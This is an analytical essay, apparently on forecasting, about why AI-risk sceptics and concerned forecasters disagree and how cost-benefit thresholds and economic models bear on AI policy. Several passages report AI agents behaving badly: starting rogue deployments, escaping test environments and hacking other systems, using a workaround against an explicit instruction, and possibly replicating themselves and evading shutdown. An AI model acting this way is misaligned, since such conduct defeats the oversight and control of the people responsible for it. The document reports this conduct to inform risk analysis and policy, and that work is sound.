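Real indicators were worth about as much as the invented one. Each person's best question was worth a median of 9.5% of the oracle among sceptics and 5.3% among concerned participants, but the two groups' best questions were mostly different. The table gives the median answers for some of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.

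| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.8% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
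| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 80% | 21% / 21% |

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is sensible if you think that people you trust will only change their minds for good reasons. But the median sceptic would not react at all if safety researchers changed their minds, so learning the answer to that question would widen the disagreement between the median members of the two groups by about 10% on average.

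#### The indicator that came out on top

The question most likely to bring the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective plans for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. One of two versions of this question was the best available for 49 of the 121 pairs.

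Even so, it would close only about 5% of the gap. In the middle pair, the sceptic was at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators reported these capabilities, the two expected to move to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 percentage points. If evaluators did not, the two expected to move to about 0.2% and 19.4%. Since both thought the second outcome more likely, the gap should shrink by about one point on average.

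The two sides would therefore converge mainly because the concerned side would become less worried as years passed without the finding. Sceptics expected the finding to raise their median estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but they put the chance of such a finding at only 1%. Concerned participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would leave less time to prepare, and others found it reassuring that evaluators would have caught the problem.

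The median forecasts of the finding itself are perhaps more useful. Sceptics gave it a 1% chance of coming by 2030, and concerned participants gave it 25%. If it comes by then, it will favour the concerned group's view of AI capabilities by a Bayes factor of 25. If it doesn't, its absence will favour the sceptics' view by a factor of only 1.3.

### Four explanations for the deadlock

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why the sides had disagreed for so long. The simplest is that they had never properly understood each other. The organisers found moderate evidence against this, since each side could list the other's main arguments roughly as that side would have put them.

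However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed an exception. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, but the sceptics left this claim out when they described that group's views. The omission matters because the sceptics' favourite argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Reciting the arguments may also take less understanding than judging them.

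The sides' different expectations for the next few years explain little of the gap between them, as the value of the best indicator shows. Most of the popular talking points had less value. Six questions, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether AI would become a partisan issue, had no value for the median person in either group. The organisers did not ask about several surprises occurring together, so a combination of indicators might still be more valuable than any single one.

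Different expectations about the long run explain more of the disagreement. Sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would surpass people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045. Many sceptics thought that robotics, widespread adoption and a long tail of difficult tasks would slow AI down even after it had become very capable.

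The two sides came much closer when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and added the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being to the list of harms. Sceptics then gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms, and concerned participants gave 40%. For the years before 2100 alone, the figures were 7.6% and 35%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when serious harm would come. The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the longer list includes many outcomes that humanity would survive, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years.

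The remaining explanation is a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and complicated predictions usually fail. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

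It isn't clear whether the two groups prefer different kinds of argument. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past must offer a theory, while their opponents can appeal to the record. On this view, the concerned group would need arguments with many steps even if its members generally distrusted such arguments. A third reader replied that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable. Both points seem right, so we would have to see how the same people argue about other subjects before blaming the dispute on their general habits of thought.

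The study was small, and people may be poor judges of how they would react to future news. One question asked how participants would respond to two AI-caused disasters of increasing size before 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected their probability of catastrophe to rise to 37%, but after an hour the median was 17%, below the group's initial estimate. One concerned participant expected to give a probability of 90%, and another 6%.

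Some participants had also given small values to questions about new AI policies and then changed their estimates because of new attention from policymakers.

### Has the best indicator resolved?

As of early December 2026, no evaluator appears to have announced that leading models have all three capabilities, and the question remains open until the end of 2030. But recent findings are relevant to each capability.

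METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents could already start "minimal" rogue deployments, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. But it also found that the agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. The second finding counts against the third capability, at least for the models METR studied.

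In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be able to replicate themselves on small devices within months, and that such a replicator would be hard to shut down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that models with under 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, struggled to complete the whole process.

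The probability of a positive answer before 2030 therefore looks much higher than the sceptics' 1%, and perhaps higher than the concerned group's 25%. Neither finding settles the question, though, because a model that can carry out most of the steps of replication in a test may still be unable to pay for computers or survive a determined attempt to remove it.

People could also dispute the resolution itself. The rules let the evaluators decide what counts as "effective", and if they disagree, a panel has to decide what most evaluators believe. One sceptic explained in 2023 that a positive answer might not worry him, because the capabilities could be present "only barely", the AI might never use them outside a test, and the news would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. If he still thinks so when evaluators report a positive result, the result won't convince him, although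 others expected it to.

### A dispute about pace

More recent forecasts suggest an indicator that may be easier to agree on, which is how fast AI improves. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' median answers for two different worlds:

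| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters on both sides said rapid progress would be riskier because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

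For 2050, the two medians are 1% and 5%. So two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree by a factor of five, because one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. By 2030 they would know who was right about the pace, and both would then have the same estimate of catastrophe. This would settle their dispute twenty years before the date of the forecast.

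Few people are that certain. If these two worlds were the only possibilities, a person's overall estimate would be 1% plus four percentage points times the chance of rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate 1.8%, and someone who gives it an 80% chance would estimate 4.2%. Even this strong a disagreement about pace makes the estimates differ only by a factor of about 2.3, so something else has to explain the rest of a fivefold difference.

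Other evidence suggests that individual experts disagree even when they assume the same pace, which the medians don't rule out. Between two surveys of AI researchers, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer, but the median estimates of extinction risk didn't change. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides expected very capable AI by 2100, but their median estimates of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by then were 12% and 0.02%.

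I suspect pace explains a good part of many disputes between estimates of 1% and 5%, but much less of those between estimates of 0.1% and 20%.

#### Can people agree on how fast AI is moving?

Some measures of the pace of AI progress are public and updated often. METR's *time horizon* is the length of software task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

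The panel's views have moved in the same direction. Over the nine months to spring 2026, panellists who answered both times raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved as shared evidence brought their views on this subject closer together.

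But a time horizon measures only one part of pace. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish what AI can do from how quickly businesses adopt it and how far it changes society. Someone who expects very capable AI soon but a slow transformation of the economy could see AI master every software benchmark and still say that the world was on the slow path. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for rethinking longer timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or carrying out more than half of AI research. Two people who chose such triggers now would have less room to reinterpret them later.

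They would also need to agree on what rapid progress means for risk. The adversarial collaboration asked about global economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, a possible result of very powerful AI. Of the 22 participants, ten said this would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Those who would become less worried reasoned that people must have learned to control AI to get so much useful work out of it. Most experts on the 2026 panel seem to see rapid progress as dangerous, but a sceptic who takes a boom as proof that people can control AI could become less worried as progress speeds up.

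### The incidents of 2026

A warning event would do little to show whether experts or superforecasters are right about catastrophe, though it might seem a more direct test of danger than economic growth or software tasks. Both groups on the 2026 panel expect an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Because the superforecasters gave the higher probability, such an event would slightly favour them, even though they were the less worried group in the 2022 tournament.

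In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported that December. One incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, was a subject of a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators at the hearing that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

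Someone who puts the risk at 5% can see these cases as early versions of what she fears. The agents got past their developers' restrictions, and the developers had not intended them to. METR's assessment included a smaller example, in which an agent used a workaround after a programmer had told it not to. If she thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now in a world heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance in a safe one, they should raise her estimate from 5% to about 7%.

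Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% can reply that any new technology used this widely will produce accidents. If he thinks the incidents were 90% likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, he should not change his estimate. He might even be reassured that the companies found the problems and told the public, and that senators held a hearing, since many sceptics had predicted that society would respond to early warnings.

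Both readings are reasonable, and the incidents don't show which is better. An incident also becomes known only if a laboratory notices it and chooses to report it. A year with many disclosures could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using agents, or that laboratories are looking harder. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many agents were running, what they could do and how closely anyone was watching them.

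The forecasts from 2023 offer a partial check on hindsight. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Qualifying behaviour included hacking and attempts by the system to spread itself. The 2026 disclosures involve some of this behaviour, though the question also requires a later attempt to disable the system. Sceptics had said that even a full "yes" would bring their median only to 0.2%, so if the incidents don't change their views, they can't fairly be accused of changing their standards of evidence afterwards.

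No one yet knows whether published estimates have changed. The panel's survey on catastrophe closed on 10 June, before the Senate hearing and Anthropic's warning about replication, and no one appears to have repeated it. Later polls aren't comparable because they used different respondents or questions. Individual researchers have publicly given alarming figures since the survey, but a few statements can't show whether the typical estimate has changed.

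The panel could find out by asking the same people the same questions again. If the incidents had made AI seem more dangerous, the estimates of risk under slow progress and under rapid progress should both have risen. If people had only become more confident that progress will be rapid, those estimates should have stayed at about 1% and 5%, and only the weight given to each would have changed.

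## When the difference between 1% and 5% changes a decision

Two people who never agree on a probability can still make the same choices. At the snow bridge, the walker and her companion both preferred the longer route, because a short detour is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 5%. If the detour had taken two days, he might have crossed while she walked round. Simple arithmetic shows which precautions one of them would take and the other would not.

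### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and has probability p if nobody takes a precaution. The precaution costs C and removes a share r of the expected loss. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution is the better choice when rpL is greater than C, which means:

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. Anyone whose estimate exceeds it should take the precaution, no matter by how much.

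The table applies the formula to three invented precautions. Both people count an AI catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 trillion, roughly eight years of the world's output.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Expected net gain at 1% | Expected net gain at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | $0.3 trillion | 10% | 0.3% | $0.7 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Slowdown of several years | $10 trillion | 50% | 2% | −$5 trillion | $15 trillion |
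| Permanent ban | $180 trillion | 90% | 20% | −$171 trillion | −$135 trillion |

Both people should pay for the testing programme and reject the ban. They disagree only about the slowdown, because its threshold lies between their estimates. Someone whose estimate is 25%, the median among attendees of the 2026 safety summit, should support all three, so people who argue about a ban usually have estimates much further apart than 1% and 5%.

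### What it would be worth to know who is right

An official who thinks the two estimates equally likely to be right has an overall estimate of 3%, and so should choose the slowdown. It has an even chance of gaining $15 trillion or losing $5 trillion, which is an average gain of $5 trillion. If she could first learn which estimate was right, she would slow AI down only if it was the 5% estimate, and her average gain would rise to $7.5 trillion. She should therefore pay up to $2.5 trillion to find out, a quarter of what the slowdown costs.

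She would pay for the testing programme and reject the ban whichever estimate was right, so learning the answer would not help her with either decision.

The value also depends on how sure she already is. It peaks at $3.75 trillion if she gives the 5% estimate a one in four chance of being right, because her overall estimate is then 2% and she has no preference between the two options. It falls to zero if she is certain of either estimate. The people who argue hardest for one of the two numbers therefore have the least reason, given their own beliefs, to pay for evidence about it.

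Real evidence is rarely conclusive. To change the official's mind about the slowdown, it would have to reduce her confidence in the 5% estimate from one half to below a quarter, which takes a Bayes factor of more than 3 in favour of 1%. A century without a catastrophe provides a factor of 1.04. Evidence that weak would not change her decision by itself, though several weak results together could, and one might be enough for somebody already close to the threshold.

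The official may also need to slow AI down even when she thinks 1% is more likely to be right than 5%. Suppose the 181-question test of bank failures had been about catastrophes and produced four events. The result would favour 1% by 2.4 to 1, but her overall estimate would still be about 2.2%, which is high enough that she should slow AI down. This is because a needless slowdown costs $5 trillion, while wrongly deciding against one costs $15 trillion.

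### How much to spend

Economists have tried to replace invented costs with measured ones. US government agencies value each life saved at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. The Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a model on this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

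Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The comparison mainly shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size.

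Spending on a large risk is justified only if it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones finds that the best amount to spend is zero when

ξT × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the expected value, in years of GDP, of the lives that the removable risk threatens. A typical American's remaining life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption today, so WTP is 120 × 1% × ½, or 0.6. Multiplying by ξT, which is 5, gives 3, so some spending is justified. If the risk were a fifth as large, the result would be 0.6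 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | about 33% |

The figures for 0.2% and 5% come from solving the paper's equation, and the rest are from the paper itself. The threshold is about 0.24%, well below both 1% and 5%. Two people with those estimates would agree that society should spend far more than it does, but disagree about whether to spend a sixth of GDP or a third.

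But the threshold moves if money is less effective. Suppose that only a fifth of the risk is removable, and that a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of that part. Either change alone still leaves the best amount above 5% of GDP for someone who puts the risk at 1%. With both changes, ξT × WTP is about 0.5 for that person and 2.4 for someone who puts the risk at 5%. The person at 1% should then spend nothing, and the person at 5% should spend 22% of GDP by Jones's equation.

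Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. When the risk was between 0 and 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33% of runs. When the risk was between 0 and 10%, it averaged 20.7% and was zero in only 13% of runs. The average risk was 1% in the first case and 5% in the second, so a fivefold increase in risk multiplied average spending by about 2.5.

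These results depend on guesses about how effective the spending would be. Nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from AI, and there may not be enough people with the right skills to spend even 1% of GDP well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk to business executives, Jones proposed a much smaller sum, $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of US GDP, and said it was easy to justify. In his main case, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 5% should both readily accept that sum.

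### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Spending on safety assumes that AI is coming anyway. An earlier paper, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), examines whether society should use AI at all if it could make everyone richer or kill everyone.

In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from consuming more.

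How quickly the multiple rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the total chance of extinction is 33%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and uses them to show how sharply the answer can change.

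Those are yearly risks, whereas 1% and 5% are usually totals for a century. A second version fits that dispute better, because in it the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. Economists use γ for how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and log utility corresponds to γ = 1.

| γ | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves mortality |
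|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones's August 2025 slides summarise the findings as a cut-off of 33% with log utility, 2% or less with stronger risk aversion, and 25% if AI also halves mortality. The 2% fits γ = 3 better than γ = 2, for which the 2023 paper gives 4.9%. With either value, someone who puts the risk at 1% would adopt the AI and someone who puts it at 5% would not, though with γ = 2 the 5% is only just above the cut-off.

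They agree in every other case in the table. With log utility, both should adopt the AI, and so should people who put the risk at 30%. If AI also halves mortality, both should adopt it whatever the value of γ.

The cut-offs are low because well-being has a ceiling. With γ = 2, an American's well-being today is six-sevenths of what it would be with infinite consumption, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one in seven (14%) risk of extinction. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7%.

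Longer lives have no such ceiling. In the model, people lose 1% of the value of the future each year to mortality and another 1% to discounting, which gives later years less weight. Halving mortality reduces the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A one in four risk of losing everything exactly cancels that gain, so the cut-off is about 25% even if AI adds no wealth.

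Some assumptions change the acceptable risk by more than the fivefold gap between 1% and 5%. Changing γ from 3 to 1 raises it by a factor of about 18, and halving mortality raises it by a factor of 14 when γ is 3. The weight given to the future also matters. Jones tries a case in which later years count for much more and AI brings infinite consumption at once. With γ = 3 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, so even someone who puts the risk at 1% should refuse. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%.

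The value of what is at stake has a similar effect in the spending model. Jones's main case counts only people alive now. If it also counts one future generation of the same size, the best share of GDP to spend rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, nearly as much as a selfish person who puts the risk at 5% should spend. In the invented cases, a loss of $1,000 trillion values each life at only $125,000. At the American figure of $10 million, every threshold would fall by a factor of 80, and both people should support the permanent ban unless they also put a higher value on the benefits that would be lost.

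People who agree on every fact about AI can also vote differently because they are not equally rich. With γ = 2, the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth, but someone with half as much to spend should accept up to 4%.

*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's model to include safety work and ordinary economic growth after the AI has been switched off. When the economy can grow by 2% a year without AI, society should run the AI for a shorter time, in one case 15 years instead of 37. The essay also considers a six-month pause that would lower a yearly risk of 1% by a twentieth or a tenth. Pausing helped only when extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the future counted for nearly as much as the present or the pause cut the risk by a tenth. The starting risk was 1% throughout, so whether to pause depended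 only on the other assumptions.

Jones also assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. This assumption favours taking the gamble. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

### Do precise estimates matter for priorities?

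If other assumptions matter this much, refining the probability may have little value. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, an online essay, argues that a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe is enough to make it the largest such risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers seem less likely to cause one. The essay concludes that people should try every promising safety project as quickly as they can, and that the list of projects would hardly change if the risk were 99%.

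This argument holds for precautions like the testing programme, whose thresholds are below 1%, and for a foundation with a fixed AI safety budget, which only needs to know which projects are best. It fails for precautions costly enough to have thresholds above 1%.

A reader who works on setting priorities replied that widely trusted estimates would be worth more to them than billions of dollars for reducing risk, because such estimates can determine whether a policy is good or bad. Their example was the race to build advanced AI. Suppose racing would raise the chance of an accidental catastrophe by half, but lower the chance of an equally bad outcome under a hostile rival by one percentage point. A government should then race if it puts the accident risk at 1% and hold back if it puts that risk at 5%, and more money for safety research wouldn't help it choose between the two.

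Other readers thought the essay focused on the wrong quantity. A decision depends on how much an action would change the risk, which is r × p in the threshold formula. Suppose $1 billion could remove a thousandth of a 5% risk from AI, or a fiftieth of a 0.5% risk from pandemics. The money would lower the risk from AI by 0.005 percentage points or the risk from pandemics by 0.01. It would be better spent on pandemics, even though they are a tenth as likely to cause the catastrophe. It would also be better spent there if the risk from AI were only 1%.

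The essay accepts this but illustrates it badly, saying that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would each make the future ten times as valuable. Both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, but only the second multiplies that chance by ten, from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth.

People's views of p and r are also likely to be connected. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool may put the risk at 1% and expect a slowdown to remove half of it. Someone who sees AI as an uncontrollable agent may put the risk at 5% and expect a slowdown to remove only a tenth of it. Both would then expect the slowdown to lower the risk by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $5 trillion to each of them, so both should refuse to pay $10 trillion for it.

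The same distinction applies to comparisons with Pascal's wager. A donor who gives money because AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe is still making a Pascal-like bet if the donation has only a one in a trillion chance of making any difference. To answer that objection, she would need to show that the donation has a reasonable chance of helping and isn't equally likely to do harm, which her 5% estimate doesn't establish.

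A single number for the risk also includes unstated assumptions about what others will do. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI risk probabilities gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Someone may likewise put the risk from AI at 1% because he expects strict regulation. Whether the risk meets the threshold for regulation depends on his estimate of the risk *without* it, which might be 5%. The reader pointed out that this estimate is hard to make for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making products that sell.

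### Can a government act on a number its citizens reject?

So far, each decision-maker has acted on their own estimate, but a government imposes its decisions even on people who think its estimate is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using forecasts of AI risk in their own decisions. But if a government stops developers from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, it owes the people and businesses who would have benefited a better explanation than a forecaster's guess.

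Their argument applies to both 5% and 1%. They point out that when billions of lives are at stake, a cost-benefit calculation can justify drastic measures even at 1%, so they say it is vital to know how little supports the figure. In the invented cases, a government that believed the risk was 0.01% should reject even the testing programme.

They also think overestimates of the risk deserve more attention than underestimates. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate it, such as worried people being more likely to enter the field, but set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They defend this by arguing that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions carry the burden of proof.

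Defenders of forecasting reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about its probability, made in a word that people interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Their critics ask how much restrictions would increase the risk, and which range they mean. Governments have to plan for other dangers without a good reference class, such as a war becoming nuclear, and a percentage at least shows others what the planners believe and whether they change their minds.

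This reply rebuts the idea that officials would reason better in words than in numbers, but it doesn't show that a number nobody can support justifies coercing people.

A stronger objection is that leaving AI unrestricted also depends on an estimate of the risk. A government that accepts the costs in the table and still refuses the slowdown is acting as if the risk were below 2%. One of the essay's readers argued that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

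Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs a special justification for using force, but not for leaving people alone. That would settle the matter if AI development affected only those who chose to take part, but it also exposes people who never agreed to the risk. Jones notes that AI companies do not bear the full consequences of the risks they impose on others. A citizen who puts the danger at 5% could reasonably reject a policy of letting AI development continue. With nuclear power, governments place the burden of proof on the operator, who must show that a reactor is safe before it runs.

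Both sides therefore bear the burden of proof. Citizens can meet it without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agree that the probability is above the threshold. People who put it at 1% and people who put it at 5% can both accept the testing programme for their own reasons, but someone who puts it at 0.01% cannot.

That person too could support a precaution if it has benefits unrelated to catastrophe. If those benefits are worth B, the threshold falls to (C − B)/(rL). If the testing programme also prevented $0.3 trillion of ordinary cybercrime, its threshold would be zero, and a government could defend it to people who think there is no chance of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies of this kind, which help even if the risk is negligible. The advice is sound, but it doesn't help a government decide on a slowdown, which has few side benefits to offset its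 cost.

### Two proposals from November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, follow much the same advice. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and recommend many kinds of defence in addition to making AI systems safe. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. Stronger hospitals and better-protected computer networks would be useful even without an AI catastrophe, so a low probability of one is enough to justify them.

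They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, to give early warning if AI progress is about to speed up. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers AI agents had written. Repeating such tests is cheap, and the results are valuable if they arrive in time to change a decision.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which in the formula means that r is large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The objection matters for policy because a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk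 has a threshold five times as high as one that costs the same and removes half.

Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
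- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, possibly through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one.
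- Further rules would moderate the pace of progress across the whole industry.

Risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators cost little compared with what the companies spend on AI, and they would also help catch ordinary faults and misuse. People who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 5% should both find them easy to accept. People with much larger disagreements apparently accept such measures too. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), writers with opposing views of AI's future agreed on transparency, independent audits and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored.

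The speed limit and the rules on pace have greater drawbacks, because they delay whatever good AI would do. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die during a delay whom AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. The table assumes, generously, that AI would halve that number and that each day of waiting postpones the improvement by a day. For a population of eight billion, it shows how much each delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to save as many lives as are lost by waiting.

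| Delay | Deaths from waiting | Reduction in risk needed | As a share of a 1% risk | As a share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.2 million | 0.014 percentage points | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 75 days | 6.2 million | 0.077 percentage points | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points | 38% | 7.5% |

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks seems easy to justify at either estimate, provided that researchers can learn anything useful in that time. To support a 75-day wait, the person at 5% needs to believe only that it removes about one part in 65 of the danger, while the person at 1% needs to believe that it removes one part in 13, which he might well doubt. By his estimate, a year's delay would have to remove more than a third of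 the danger, so he would probably oppose it while she supported it. These figures count only one wait, and a company that had to wait before every new model would lose that time repeatedly. They also leave out future generations, and including them would favour waiting.

Postponing the decision until the evidence improves is also risky. Amodei earlier wanted to start with transparency laws, so that companies' disclosures could guide stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, while governments move slowly.

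According to Stanton, Amodei would let the government block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", after a well-defined administrative process. This would bring the dispute back in a sharper form, because officials would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable. If they set the limit at 2%, a regulator who believed the risk was 1% would approve the model and one who believed it was 5% would block it, even if both had read the same test results. Officials could avoid arguing over the percentage by setting limits on what tests can measure, such as whether the model can copy itself to outside computers and evade removal. Companies would then know in advance what would stop a release, but officials would still have some estimate of the danger in mind when they chose those limits.
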